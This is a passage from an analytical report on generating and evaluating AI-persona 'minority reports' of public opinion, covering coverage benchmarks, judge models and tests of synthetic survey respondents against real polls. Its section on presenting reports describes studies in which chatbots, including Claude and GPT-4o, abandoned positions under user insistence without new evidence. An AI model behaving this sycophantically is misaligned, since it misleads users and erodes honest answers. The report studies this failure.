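| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Having the AI relay juniors' views was meant to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas. The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors, though the groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and all the participants were Korean. An earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that juniors felt less alone with a devil's advocate, but their psychological safety did not rise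 significantly. Readers might likewise discount the views in a minority report because an AI presents them, so a real resident's opinion may be better left in the resident's own words.

### Whether to say who holds a view

When a report attaches a view to a social group, a councillor can see whose interests are at stake and whom to consult. "Some wheelchair users need to park within 50 metres of the clinic" is more useful than "some people need parking". Leaving out the group can also hide that a policy would repeatedly harm the same people.

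A minority report can mistakenly present one persona's answer as the view of everyone who shares its label. If the second supporter of the charge were a wheelchair user, the report might wrongly suggest that disabled residents want drivers to pay, when hardly any do. The risk also varies by group. Lutz and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions were among the most varied for male personas and clearly less varied for nonbinary ones. In survey answers, however, Black personas were closest to the real respondents and white personas were furthest away, so stereotyped prose doesn't always mean inaccurate answers.

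A good compromise is to attach each view to the circumstances that explain it. For example, attributing the plumber's view to "someone who carries heavy tools" makes the reason clear without claiming anything about plumbers, men or people who left school at 16. The report should name a social group only when it has evidence from real members, and should then mention disagreement within the group.

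### Whether to give percentages

Sorensen and colleagues suggested reporting how much support each view has, because listing views without numbers risks false balance. But a count from personas chosen for variety doesn't measure that support, so the report should not turn "2 of 40 personas" into "5% of residents".

Statistical error bars would make this worse by giving a false impression of caution. For 2 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 17%, but that range accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample, and these personas were not drawn at random from the city.

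*DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, shows how a study's design can determine its numbers. It used seven personas, including an industry group, a law firm and an individual, and gave them equal weight regardless of how many real commenters each represented. Personas that made more claims still had more influence on the combined results, so a percentage calculated from those claims would partly measure how much each persona wrote.

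The report can record where a view came from by giving the number of personas that expressed it, such as "2 of 40 personas, chosen for variety". An estimate of public support belongs in a separate column with its own source, ideally a survey. If there is no source, the column should be marked "unknown", and even the label "majority view" needs a note that it refers to the personas.

### Deciding which views are reasonable

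Some views are rare because they are wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that deliberately surfaced minority opinions may be fringe or incorrect. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could train a community model on hateful posts and add it to their system. A report that would otherwise keep every small group therefore needs a way to exclude some.

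It helps to separate factual claims from values before judging the whole view. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons. The personas argued about personal freedom and the duty to protect others, which people can weigh differently. The plain model, answering as someone refusing the vaccine, wrote, "I believe that the vaccine is not safe". Large trials and years of monitoring contradict that factual claim as a general statement, so presenting it as one side of a dispute would mislead readers.

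When an answer contains a false claim, the researcher can remove it and see what remains. Suppose one of the nine personas that oppose any change says that exhaust fumes are harmless and that the last bus leaves before her shift ends. The report should keep her objection about the bus and, if it mentions the fumes, correct the claim in the same sentence. If removing the false claim leaves nothing, the view doesn't belong in the list of reasonable positions. Where the evidence is unsettled, as it may be for the effect on local shops, the report should describe the uncertainty instead of choosing a side.

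Who should make these decisions is harder to settle. Experts can catch errors that most readers would miss, and a strict limit prevents a determined fringe from gaining attention just by being different. But experts also have political views, and a dissenting position can look unreasonable until people examine it. Leaving the decision to the model would hide it among the model's other choices. A small panel seems better, made up of people on different sides of the dispute and an expert to check the facts. The panel should publish its rule and a list of what it excluded, and should never exclude a view just because few personas hold it.

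### Presenting the report to a reader

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a chatbot can express many views across all its conversations and still agree with each user. Suppose every resident tells the chatbot their position on cars and it agrees with them. Its answers would divide 62, 25, 10 and 3 percent, exactly as the city does. The chatbot would achieve distributional pluralism, but no resident would hear an opposing view from it.

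Vishwarupe and colleagues want a chatbot to say that its view is one of several, point out conflicts with other views, and change its position only for a reason. They call this last behaviour repair. They also ran a small experiment, though their argument doesn't depend on it. In 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, a user made a claim and then insisted on it without giving new evidence. Claude moved towards the user's claim in 73.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81.4%. Of the replies that changed position, only 18.4% of Claude's and 11.2% of GPT-4o's did so for what the coders considered good reasons.

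The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and about a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so agreeing wasn't always a fault. Coders also had to count unclear cases as giving in to pressure, which probably makes the models look worse, although the researchers call their figure for giving in a lower bound. They acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason. They tested general advice, not minority reports, and did not measure how many views disappear once a model knows what the user believes. Still, the problem is easy to guard against by writing the report before the model learns the reader's opinion and keeping that version fixed when the reader objects.

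Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, propose replacing the single voice with several personas shown at once. In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher answer side by side, leaving the reader to compare them. They list eight design choices, including how many voices to show, how to label them, what order they speak in, and who selects them. The proposal comes from a review of earlier research, and they did not test the interface with users.

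Separate voices would stop a summary from turning the plumber's proposal into an objection, but they have drawbacks. Four equal columns make the views look equally common, and a named character with a photograph can look like a real witness. Ghosh and colleagues warn that users who choose the voices may pick only disagreement they find comfortable. They also describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. Readers may mistake agreement among several personas from one model for independent support.

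A fixed list of the four positions is probably a better starting point for the councillor than four characters. Each position could link to the answers it came from, with labels such as "written by an AI model as an invented plumber". Readers could follow the link to question the plumber, but they couldn't remove his view from the list.

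## Measuring whether the report covers the views people hold

The councillor's report lists four positions on the car-free centre, but it can't show whether residents hold those four or whether a fifth is missing. The researcher can't find out by adding more personas, because personas produced the list, or by measuring how varied their answers are. The researcher needs a reference sample of real residents who state their own views and then read the report.

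### Building a human standard

Each resident writes down their view before reading the report, so that the report can't influence it. Residents then vote on one another's statements, and a program groups people who voted alike into opinion clusters. Residents also read the report and rate how well it represents their view. The report covers a cluster if the people in it give high enough ratings.

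These residents should not be the people whose interviews or survey answers went into the personas. Otherwise the test would mostly show that the report repeats its sources.

Grouping people by their votes also avoids the error in the study of book reviews, which put opposing opinions in the same cluster. People who want drivers to pay the charge would vote for a statement that supports it and against one that rejects it, so they would be grouped separately from people who oppose it.

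In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as religion, parenting and work. The researchers put the questions to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

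Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, they wrote a short answer and then read the eight responses in random order. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted on at least ten statements by other people. The first participants had few statements to vote on, so the researchers added some from a pilot study and some written by a model.

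The clustering program was adapted from Polis, a system for large public consultations. For each question, it tried many settings and kept the one that separated people most clearly, rather than fixing the number of clusters in advance. Participants approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own cluster and 49% of those by other people. The clusters therefore reflect real differences of opinion, although they overlap.

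A model's coverage of question x is the share of clusters whose average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The OvertonScore is the average over all n questions:

Coverage(M, x) = clusters with a mean rating of 4 or more / all clusters

OvertonScore(M) = (1/n) · Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ)

The paper's formal definition counts a view as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but averaging their ratings can give a different result when they disagree. If three people give a 5 and two give a 1, the mean is 3.4 and the cluster counts as missed, even though most of its members feel fully represented.

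### How much the models covered

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, after adjustment for question difficulty. Only the lowest score, from Gemma 3 27B, differed significantly from the average. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a cluster as covered if any of the eight responses satisfied it, the score rose to 0.69. That score is a useful target for a persona system, because a report that takes 20 requests to produce should cover more views than eight plain answers combined, not just more than a single plain answer.

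The best model depended on the subject, so a method that covers people's views on parenting may do much worse on traffic. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest. On the others, DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini second lowest. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that o4-mini scored highest.

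The standard also applies only to the people who supplied it, in this case Americans. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed research up to October 2026 and found no eligible study that measured this kind of coverage separately for different countries or social groups. They suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

Missing rare views can't be the only reason for the low scores. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six clusters, not even the one with 61% of the participants. This may be because an answer that gives each side a little space represents everybody only partly. A minority report could have the same problem, because a reader whose view takes up one paragraph of four might reasonably give the report a 3. It may be better to ask readers whether the report states their view fairly.

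Sounding balanced isn't good evidence of coverage either. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the political questions with readers' judgments of political slant from another study. The models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a bland centrist answer could easily seem neutral while representing few people.

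### When weighting hides the missing views

Suppose 200 parents answer a different question, whether schools should ban phones, and then rate a report on it. Their votes produce five clusters.

| Cluster | Share of parents | Mean rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban phones all day | 50% | 4.4 | Yes |
| Ban them only in lessons | 25% | 4.1 | Yes |
| Let each school decide | 12% | 3.6 | No |
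| Let parents decide | 8% | 2.9 | No |
| Use phones for teaching | 5% | 2.2 | No |

The report covers two of the five clusters, so its coverage is 0.40. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each cluster by its size. The two covered clusters have weights of 0.50 and 0.25, so the weighted score is 0.75. The average rating across all 200 parents is 4.0, which makes the report look even better because it ignores the clusters.

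Weighting makes sense when the aim is to represent as many people as possible. The researchers introduced it to keep a long tail of very rare views from dominating the score. But a minority report that fails the three smallest clusters should not score 0.75. If the researcher rewrote it so that the smallest cluster gave it a 4, the unweighted score would rise by 0.20 but the weighted score by only 0.05, so someone trying to improve the weighted score would have little reason to make that change.

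In the real data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 clusters on a question about gay conversion therapy. Its unweighted score was 0.15, but its weighted score was 0.82 because those two clusters contained most of the participants.

The unweighted score also doesn't show which clusters a report covers. The phone report would still get 0.40 if it covered only the two smallest. It is better to report coverage of small clusters separately and to name the missing ones. The actual phone report covers none of the three clusters below 20%. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing coverage studies for not discussing which topics models leave out. A researcher who knows that a report omits parents who want to decide for themselves can add them, but can't tell what to add from a score of 0.40 alone.

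The researcher should also publish the mean ratings, because coverage depends on the chosen threshold. Lowering it from 4 to 3.5 would raise the phone report's unweighted coverage to 0.60 and its weighted coverage to 0.87. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0, and the top three models stayed the same. That supports their comparison between models, but it doesn't show which threshold gives the right level of coverage.

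### What the automated judge can replace

Recruiting people to rate every draft would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and ratings of seven responses, and it predicted the participant's rating of the eighth. They did this only for the 15 political questions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other seven ratings, so reading the text added little.

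The judge's main result is a correlation of 0.88 between its ranking of the models and the human ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But each test replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. A judge that put each model in a random position would still have averaged about 0.84.

A stricter comparison uses the published scores to rank all eight models. The judge's ranking and the human ranking have a correlation of only about 0.26. The judge's biggest error was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it put first and people put seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. Many of the human scores were close together, so a second group of people might also have ranked the models differently.

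Even perfect agreement on rank would not show that the coverage scores are accurate. The ranking would stay the same if a judge added 0.2 to every model's score, or if it wrongly credited every model with covering the same rare view. Someone with only one report has nothing to rank and needs to know how many views it covers and which ones it misses.

The judge also relies on real people's statements, votes and ratings for the question at hand, so it can't replace a reference sample on a new question. It is more useful for choosing between drafts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using it to narrow down the candidates before people rate those that remain. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four, compared with two expected by chance.

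### Scores for systems with several voices

OvertonBench scores ordinary chatbot responses, and nobody appears to have published an OvertonBench score for a persona-prompting system. The closest results are in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), which used a modified version of the test with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so its scores aren't comparable with the human scores.

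| System | Score on the modified test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to cover more views | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, with six community models | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 0.337 |

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating itself. The trained model lists perspectives, each under a name, and then summarises them. Its output looks much like a minority report, although the model never answers as the people it names.

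GPT-5.4 with a simple instruction scored higher than the six community models together. But it is much more capable than those models, so the result doesn't show that representing views separately is useless. A fair test would use one model throughout and compare a plain answer, an answer to a request for several perspectives, and a report built from personas. The same people would rate all three.

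### When the user reveals a belief

Online discussions can also supply a human standard. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a test built from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. The test splits the comments into single claims, groups the claims that express the same view, and summarises each group. The model under test is then prompted for several opinions, such as ten, in one reply, and a judge model checks which of the human views appear. This prompt is closer to a minority report than an ordinary question is, because it explicitly calls for a range of views.

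When the prompt revealed the user's belief, coverage fell because the models left out opposing views. A stated belief also made GPT-4.1 less accurate at judging which opinions were popular. In an additional experiment on personal disputes, Mundada and colleagues showed it pairs of opinions from the same thread and asked which had more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time when the user stated no belief and 71.2% when the user did. Both effects matter for a minority report, which has to include rare views and identify them as rare.

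*ELEPHANT* tested 11 models on both sides of the same moral conflicts and found a related pattern. The models tended to affirm whichever side the user presented as their own.

A researcher can measure this effect by producing the report once with a neutral prompt and again with prompts that state different beliefs, then comparing the coverage. If the phone report covers two clusters when the prompt is neutral, but only one when a parent says they support an all-day ban, the neutral score of 0.40 would overstate the coverage that parent gets. The researcher's own wording can also reveal a belief. For example, "What are people's objections to closing the centre?" treats closure as the default.

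Reddit is a convenient source, but its users are disproportionately male, and votes in a thread come only from people who chose to read it. When a reviewer raised this problem, Mundada and colleagues agreed to interpret their results as specific to Reddit. The models may also have been trained on some of these threads, which would inflate their coverage.

### Counting views that nobody holds

A system can raise its coverage by listing more and more views, including invented ones. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with what they call validity, also known as precision:

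Coverage = human views that appear in the report / all human views

Precision = reported views that match a human view / all reported views

Suppose the phone report lists only the two most popular positions. Its coverage is 0.40 and its precision is 1, since parents hold both. The researcher asks the model for more views, and the next version lists eight. Five match the five clusters of parents, but the other three, including a proposal to make families pay for phone lockers, match nothing that any parent wrote. Coverage rises to 1, but precision falls to 5/8, or 0.625. The report presents seven minority views, and its readers can't tell that three of them have no known supporters.

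Repetition can inflate precision. If the report split "let parents decide" into two differently worded entries and both counted as matches, precision would rise to 6/9, or 0.67, with no new view added. Each human view should therefore match only one entry. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition, their model wrote longer and longer responses to increase its coverage. With the reward, length levelled off and coverage was about the same.

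Neither measure can realistically reach 1. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five models with people on creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for everyday objects. It counted a human response as covered if a model's response was close enough to it in meaning. On the object task, a second human sample of the same size covered 89% of the first sample's responses, and 90% of the second sample's responses fell within the range of the first. The figures for contested questions may differ, but a second sample of residents would be a fairer comparison than a perfect score.

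Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two measures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' average coverage on the object task from 21% to 50%, but reduced the share of responses within the human range from 97% to 92%. That might suit someone collecting ideas, but in a minority report, each extra response outside the human range could become an opinion attributed to people who don't hold it.

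People may still hold an unmatched view, though. If 3% of people hold a view, there is a 16% chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them, and if 1% hold it, the chance is 55%. The report should list an unmatched view as "no supporters found among 60 residents" rather than as false.

The researcher can learn more by adding the unmatched views to the statements that residents vote on. Some people may support the phone lockers even though nobody thought to mention them. Agreeing with a suggested view is weaker evidence of holding it than raising it unprompted, so the report should record which views came from people and which came from the model.

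### Rare clusters and unfamiliar views

The clusters that matter most in a report on minority opinions also have the fewest participants. With 60 participants, a 5% cluster has three members. If they rate a response 5, 4 and 3, the mean is 4 and the cluster counts as covered. If the last rating were 2, the mean would be about 3.7 and the cluster would count as missed.

Some OvertonBench clusters were even smaller. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine clusters. Those four together contained 6.6% of the participants, or only four people, so each must have been a single person. In the unweighted score, each counted as much as the largest cluster. On whether to fire government workers, the program found 19 clusters among about 60 people. A one-person cluster may represent a real minority opinion, or just someone who voted on an unusual selection of statements.

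Measuring whether a report covers a rare view takes far more people than finding that view once. A random sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least five supporters of a view held by 3% of the population. The researcher could instead look for likely supporters, but their share of the sample would not measure public support. In either case, the researcher should state the number of people in each cluster.

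An automated judge with good overall accuracy can still misjudge these views. Mundada and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand, and people agreed with 80 of them. In most of the other 20, the judge had counted an opinion as a match when it was on the same topic as the human view but differed slightly from it. The check used a balanced set, so presumably about 50 of the decisions were matches. If nearly all 20 errors were among those 50, up to 40% of the judge's matches were wrong, and a measured coverage of 0.60 could mean a true coverage as low as 0.36.

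Mundada and colleagues point out that the judge was lenient towards every model, so their comparisons still hold. But leniency is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a report includes a particular rare view. A lenient judge could count "some residents worry about people who need vans" as covering the plumber's proposal to charge drivers.

Concessions can cause similar errors. Nie and colleagues found that models asked to count and match opinions tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point. For example, "A charge would raise money for trams, but it would be unfair" is an argument against the charge, but a judge could count it as support.

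Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially on views that the judge's training is unlikely to have covered well. A random sample would contain few decisions about such views, so the researcher should check every decision about the smallest clusters. The best people to ask are those who hold the view. For example, five residents who want drivers to pay could read the paragraph about the charge in a few minutes and say whether it describes what they want.

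## Testing persona answers against survey data

Five residents can say whether a paragraph about charging drivers describes what they want, but not how many people agree with them. In the councillor's report, the figures in the column for public support must come from a survey, or the column should be marked "unknown". Personas could fill that column only if they give each answer about as often as residents do. A researcher can test this by asking the personas questions that real people have already answered.

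The researcher takes a finished survey and copies each respondent's recorded traits, such as age, education and party, into a persona, leaving out the answer to the question under test. The model then receives that question with the same wording and options as in the survey, including "don't know" if respondents were offered it. If the survey gives some respondents extra weight, for example because too few young people replied, their personas get the same weight.

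Every synthetic respondent now has a human counterpart, so the researcher can compare the two groups' average answers and the spread of their answers, and can also compare each persona's answer with its counterpart's. Personas can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the others.

### Two measures of distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

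TV(P, H) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − H(y)|

P(y) is the share of personas that give answer y, and H(y) is the share of people who do. The error is the share of persona answers that would have to change for P to match H, which is the measure Meister and colleagues used.

Some options have an order, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Total variation distance ignores it, so confusing the two ends of the scale counts no more than confusing neighbours. Wasserstein distance instead counts how many steps the answers would have to move:

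W(P, H) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_H(k)|, summed over every option k except the last

F(k) is the share of answers at or below option k. Santurkar and colleagues measured distance along the answer scale this way. The measure treats all steps between options as equal. It makes no sense for the four positions on the car question, because "charge drivers" has no fixed place between the others.

Suppose a survey asks residents whether they agree that drivers should pay to enter the centre, and the researcher asks two sets of personas the same question.

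| | People | Persona set A | Persona set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Somewhat disagree (2) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Somewhat agree (3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Strongly agree (4) | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Total variation distance | | 20 points | 20 points |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0.5 steps | 0.5 steps |
| Average answer | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

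For set A, the differences are 20, 0, 10 and 10 points. They add up to 40 points, half of which is 20. The running totals are 60, 90 and 100% for the personas and 40, 70 and 90% for people. These totals differ by 20, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 50 points, or half a step.

Set B has the same two distances as set A. But no persona in set A strongly agrees, while in set B twice as many personas strongly agree as people do. A researcher who published only the distances would hide that set A is missing the rarest answer. Set A's standard deviation, only two-thirds of the human one, suggests a problem, but the surest check is to print the persona share for every option beside the human share.

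Matching individuals is a poor check on its own because it can favor a set of personas with no minority opinions. A set that all strongly disagreed would give the same answer as 40% of their counterparts, while a set with exactly the right proportions, assigned at random, would match only 30% on average (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Correlation avoids this problem because it measures whether people who agree more strongly also have personas that agree more strongly. Randomly assigned answers have an average correlation of zero, and correlation can't be calculated if all the personas give the same answer.

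No distance will be exactly zero, because two random samples from the same city also differ. With 100 people and 100 perfectly accurate personas, chance alone would produce a total variation distance of about 9 points on this question. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 3 points. Researchers can estimate the distance due to chance by splitting the human respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between them, as Moon and colleagues did.

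### Early promise and early doubts

The idea became popular with *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories taken from thousands of respondents to American surveys. The model's answers matched the survey data closely enough that they argued a model could reflect how people's ideas, attitudes and circumstances are related. They called the results "silicon samples", a name companies and researchers still use.

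A year later, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The researchers based their personas on 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each persona had one respondent's age, race, gender, education, income, marital status, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. Answering as each persona, the model rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers generated 30 synthetic respondents for every real one, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

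The personas' average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, and the groups came out in roughly the same order. One standard deviation is a generous margin, though, because individual ratings on such a scale can easily differ by 20 or 30 points. The personas' ratings also varied much less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups. Averaging the 30 synthetic answers for each person would have narrowed the spread, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers used only the first answer when they calculated uncertainty.

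They showed the practical consequence by planning an imaginary survey to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. In the human data, the increase was 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the synthetic data, it was 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Someone who relied on the personas would conclude that 33 respondents were enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, but the human figures imply that about 300 are needed.

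Personas reproduced average opinions more reliably than they reproduced the relationships between traits and opinions. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each trait was related to each rating, once with people's answers and once with the personas'. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. A researcher using personas might therefore conclude that older people are warmer towards a group when they are actually colder. In a minority report, such an error would attribute a rare view to the wrong people, even if the view's overall share were right.

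The results also depended on which traits the prompt included. Personas with only political traits did about as well as the full ones, while personas with only demographic traits did much worse on parties, ideological groups, gay people and Muslims. The wording took some trial and error because early prompts often led the model to refuse or to write open-ended text that was hard to process, according to the paper's supporting information. Another team might reasonably have chosen a different prompt and obtained different numbers.

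Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing the order of the details in a persona could shift overall results by ten percentage points or more. Hu and Collier had found hardly any effect from reordering, but they mostly tested judgments of texts rather than the political opinions that pollsters measure. Until it's clear when order matters, a researcher should run the test with several orders and report the range of results.

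Persona answers can also change over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June results were close to the April ones, but OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. The personas were supposed to be answering in 2016 or 2020, so changes in public opinion during those three months should not have affected their ratings. A test result therefore applies only to the model version tested. The researcher has to repeat the test after an update, or use an open model and keep a copy.

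### Digital twins of 2,000 people

GPT-3.5 is now old, and its personas had about ten traits each. A fairer test would use more information about each person, as digital twins are meant to do. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, economic choices, reasoning and background. Each person took about two and a half hours to answer them, over four sessions. The last session repeated earlier questions to measure how consistently people answered.

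*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) describes two earlier studies that reported high "relative accuracy", which is the digital twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people's own earlier answers. The twins built from Park and colleagues' interviews reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. The Twin-2K-500 twins answered correctly 72% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 88%.

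These percentages sound better than they are, because the useful part of the scale runs only from 75% to 100%. In Park and colleagues' revised results, guessing the most common answer for everyone already has a relative accuracy of 75% (59.3% divided by 79.5%), although that guess uses no information about any individual and contains no minority opinions.

Peng and colleagues then compared twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes in a series of new studies. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of them, or 94%. The average correlation between a twin's answer and its counterpart's was about 0.2, so a twin's answer would typically explain about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in people's answers. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because people answer inconsistently, but a correlation this low could still be improved a great deal.

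Even a weak correlation can help find people with rare views. Suppose 3% of residents want drivers to pay, 3% of their twins say so, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. About 22% of the residents whose twins want drivers to pay would want it themselves, so interviewing those residents first would find supporters about seven times as fast as interviewing at random. This assumes that twins express the view as often as people do. If the twins' answers vary less than people's, few or no twins may express it.

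### The Pew experiment

Pew Research Center, whose surveys many of these tests use as their standard, published its own experiment in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) built digital twins and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality polls of the public. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

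Two of the faults that the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* describes matter most for minority opinions. The twins gave some answers almost unanimously, and they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Suppose 80% of people support a policy and 98% of twins do. The gap is 18 points, which is not extreme for this kind of test, but the share of dissenters has fallen from one in five to one in fifty. The exaggerated differences suggest that the twins disagree too much between groups and too little within them.

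The errors for Republicans and Black adults also limit what a researcher can conclude from a good overall result. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two swapped groups. The researcher should therefore calculate the distances separately for each group with enough respondents. Small groups need particular care because the human figures for them are also uncertain.

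Pew has an interest in the result, since it conducts polls and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But Peng and colleagues reached a similar finding, even though they had reason to want digital twins to work.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, raises a more basic objection. Pew found that synthetic and real samples differed, but he questions which we should trust, since people who answer online surveys don't perfectly represent the public either. He also separates measurement from prediction. An election result is a definite number that a model can predict by any method, while "the share of people who support a charge" depends partly on how someone asks.

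Survey respondents, unlike personas, hold opinions of their own, but survey data still needs checking before it is used as the standard, especially for rare answers. Pew Research Center warns that opt-in polls, which anyone can join, have produced false results for young adults and for rare behaviours and beliefs, such as belief in conspiracy theories. If 4% of respondents click at random on a question with four options, those clicks give each option about one percentage point, even an option that nobody supports. A persona set that correctly gave that option zero would then appear to have missed a minority opinion. Drawing the sample at random from the population reduces this risk, though Pew adds that such polls can still be badly wrong if researchers weight them incorrectly.

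### Where personas come close

Personas match survey results best on widely discussed questions that people answer largely along party lines. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll came within 2.1 percentage points of the human figure on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

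This was a clear improvement on the company's first attempt. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gave models the traits of 1,500 people from a real survey. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results, in which the models missed the real shares on the same two subjects by 4 to 23 points. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups and as high as 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump.

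In the early test, about 3% of people chose "don't know", but even the best model almost never did. Losing a 3% answer adds only about 3 points to the total variation distance. With 1,000 people and 1,000 personas, chance alone would produce a distance of that size on the four-option question above, so a researcher looking only at the distance could easily dismiss the loss as noise.

A list of missing answers is more informative. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, asked 2,000 American adults those questions, and generated synthetic answers from the same adults' traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* charts the options that more than 5% of people chose but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents did. In the worked example, "strongly agree" would be on that list. A 5% cut-off would miss the 3%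 who answered "don't know", so a report on minority opinions needs a lower cut-off and a larger human sample.

The accompanying *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* concluded that synthetic answers are best suited to political research, and called this "a damning finding" because they were inaccurate even there. That may be too harsh on the best results, since an error of 2 points is small for a poll, and Verasight has a commercial reason to emphasise failures. But 2 points is a large error for a rare view. If personas put support for charging drivers at 3% and could be wrong by 2 points either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Nobody has shown that errors on local transport questions are even that small.

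Personas also suit familiar partisan questions because a persona that includes a party gives the model most of the information needed to predict, for example, approval of a president. This has little to do with rare opinions. The model can miss the people who disagree with their own party and hardly change the total, because there are few of them. The same persona would be much less useful on a question like the car-free centre, where views may depend less on party.

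### When the model already knows the result

Language models learn from news reports about polls, academic papers that analyse polls, and sometimes the published data, so a model's training data may include the answer to a test question. Suppose a newspaper reported that 10% of residents strongly agreed with charging drivers. A model trained on that article can reproduce the figure without any information about why residents hold that view. The researcher would find a small distance between the personas' answers and the survey results, and might then trust the same personas on a question about parking permits, for which the model has no figure to reproduce.

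Memory helps most when a model outputs the shares directly, as in Özkan's election example. It can also help personas indirectly, if the model has learned how people with certain traits answered a well-known question. In the worst case, the model's training data may include the individual records from which the researcher built the personas.

Bisbee and colleagues deliberately gave ChatGPT an easy test. They used two years of one of the best-known American political surveys, both from before the model's training data ended. The results were often significantly worse on other questions and surveys, including some from other countries. Memorized survey data could explain the difference, but the model could also do better on famous questions because it has read more of people's arguments about them.

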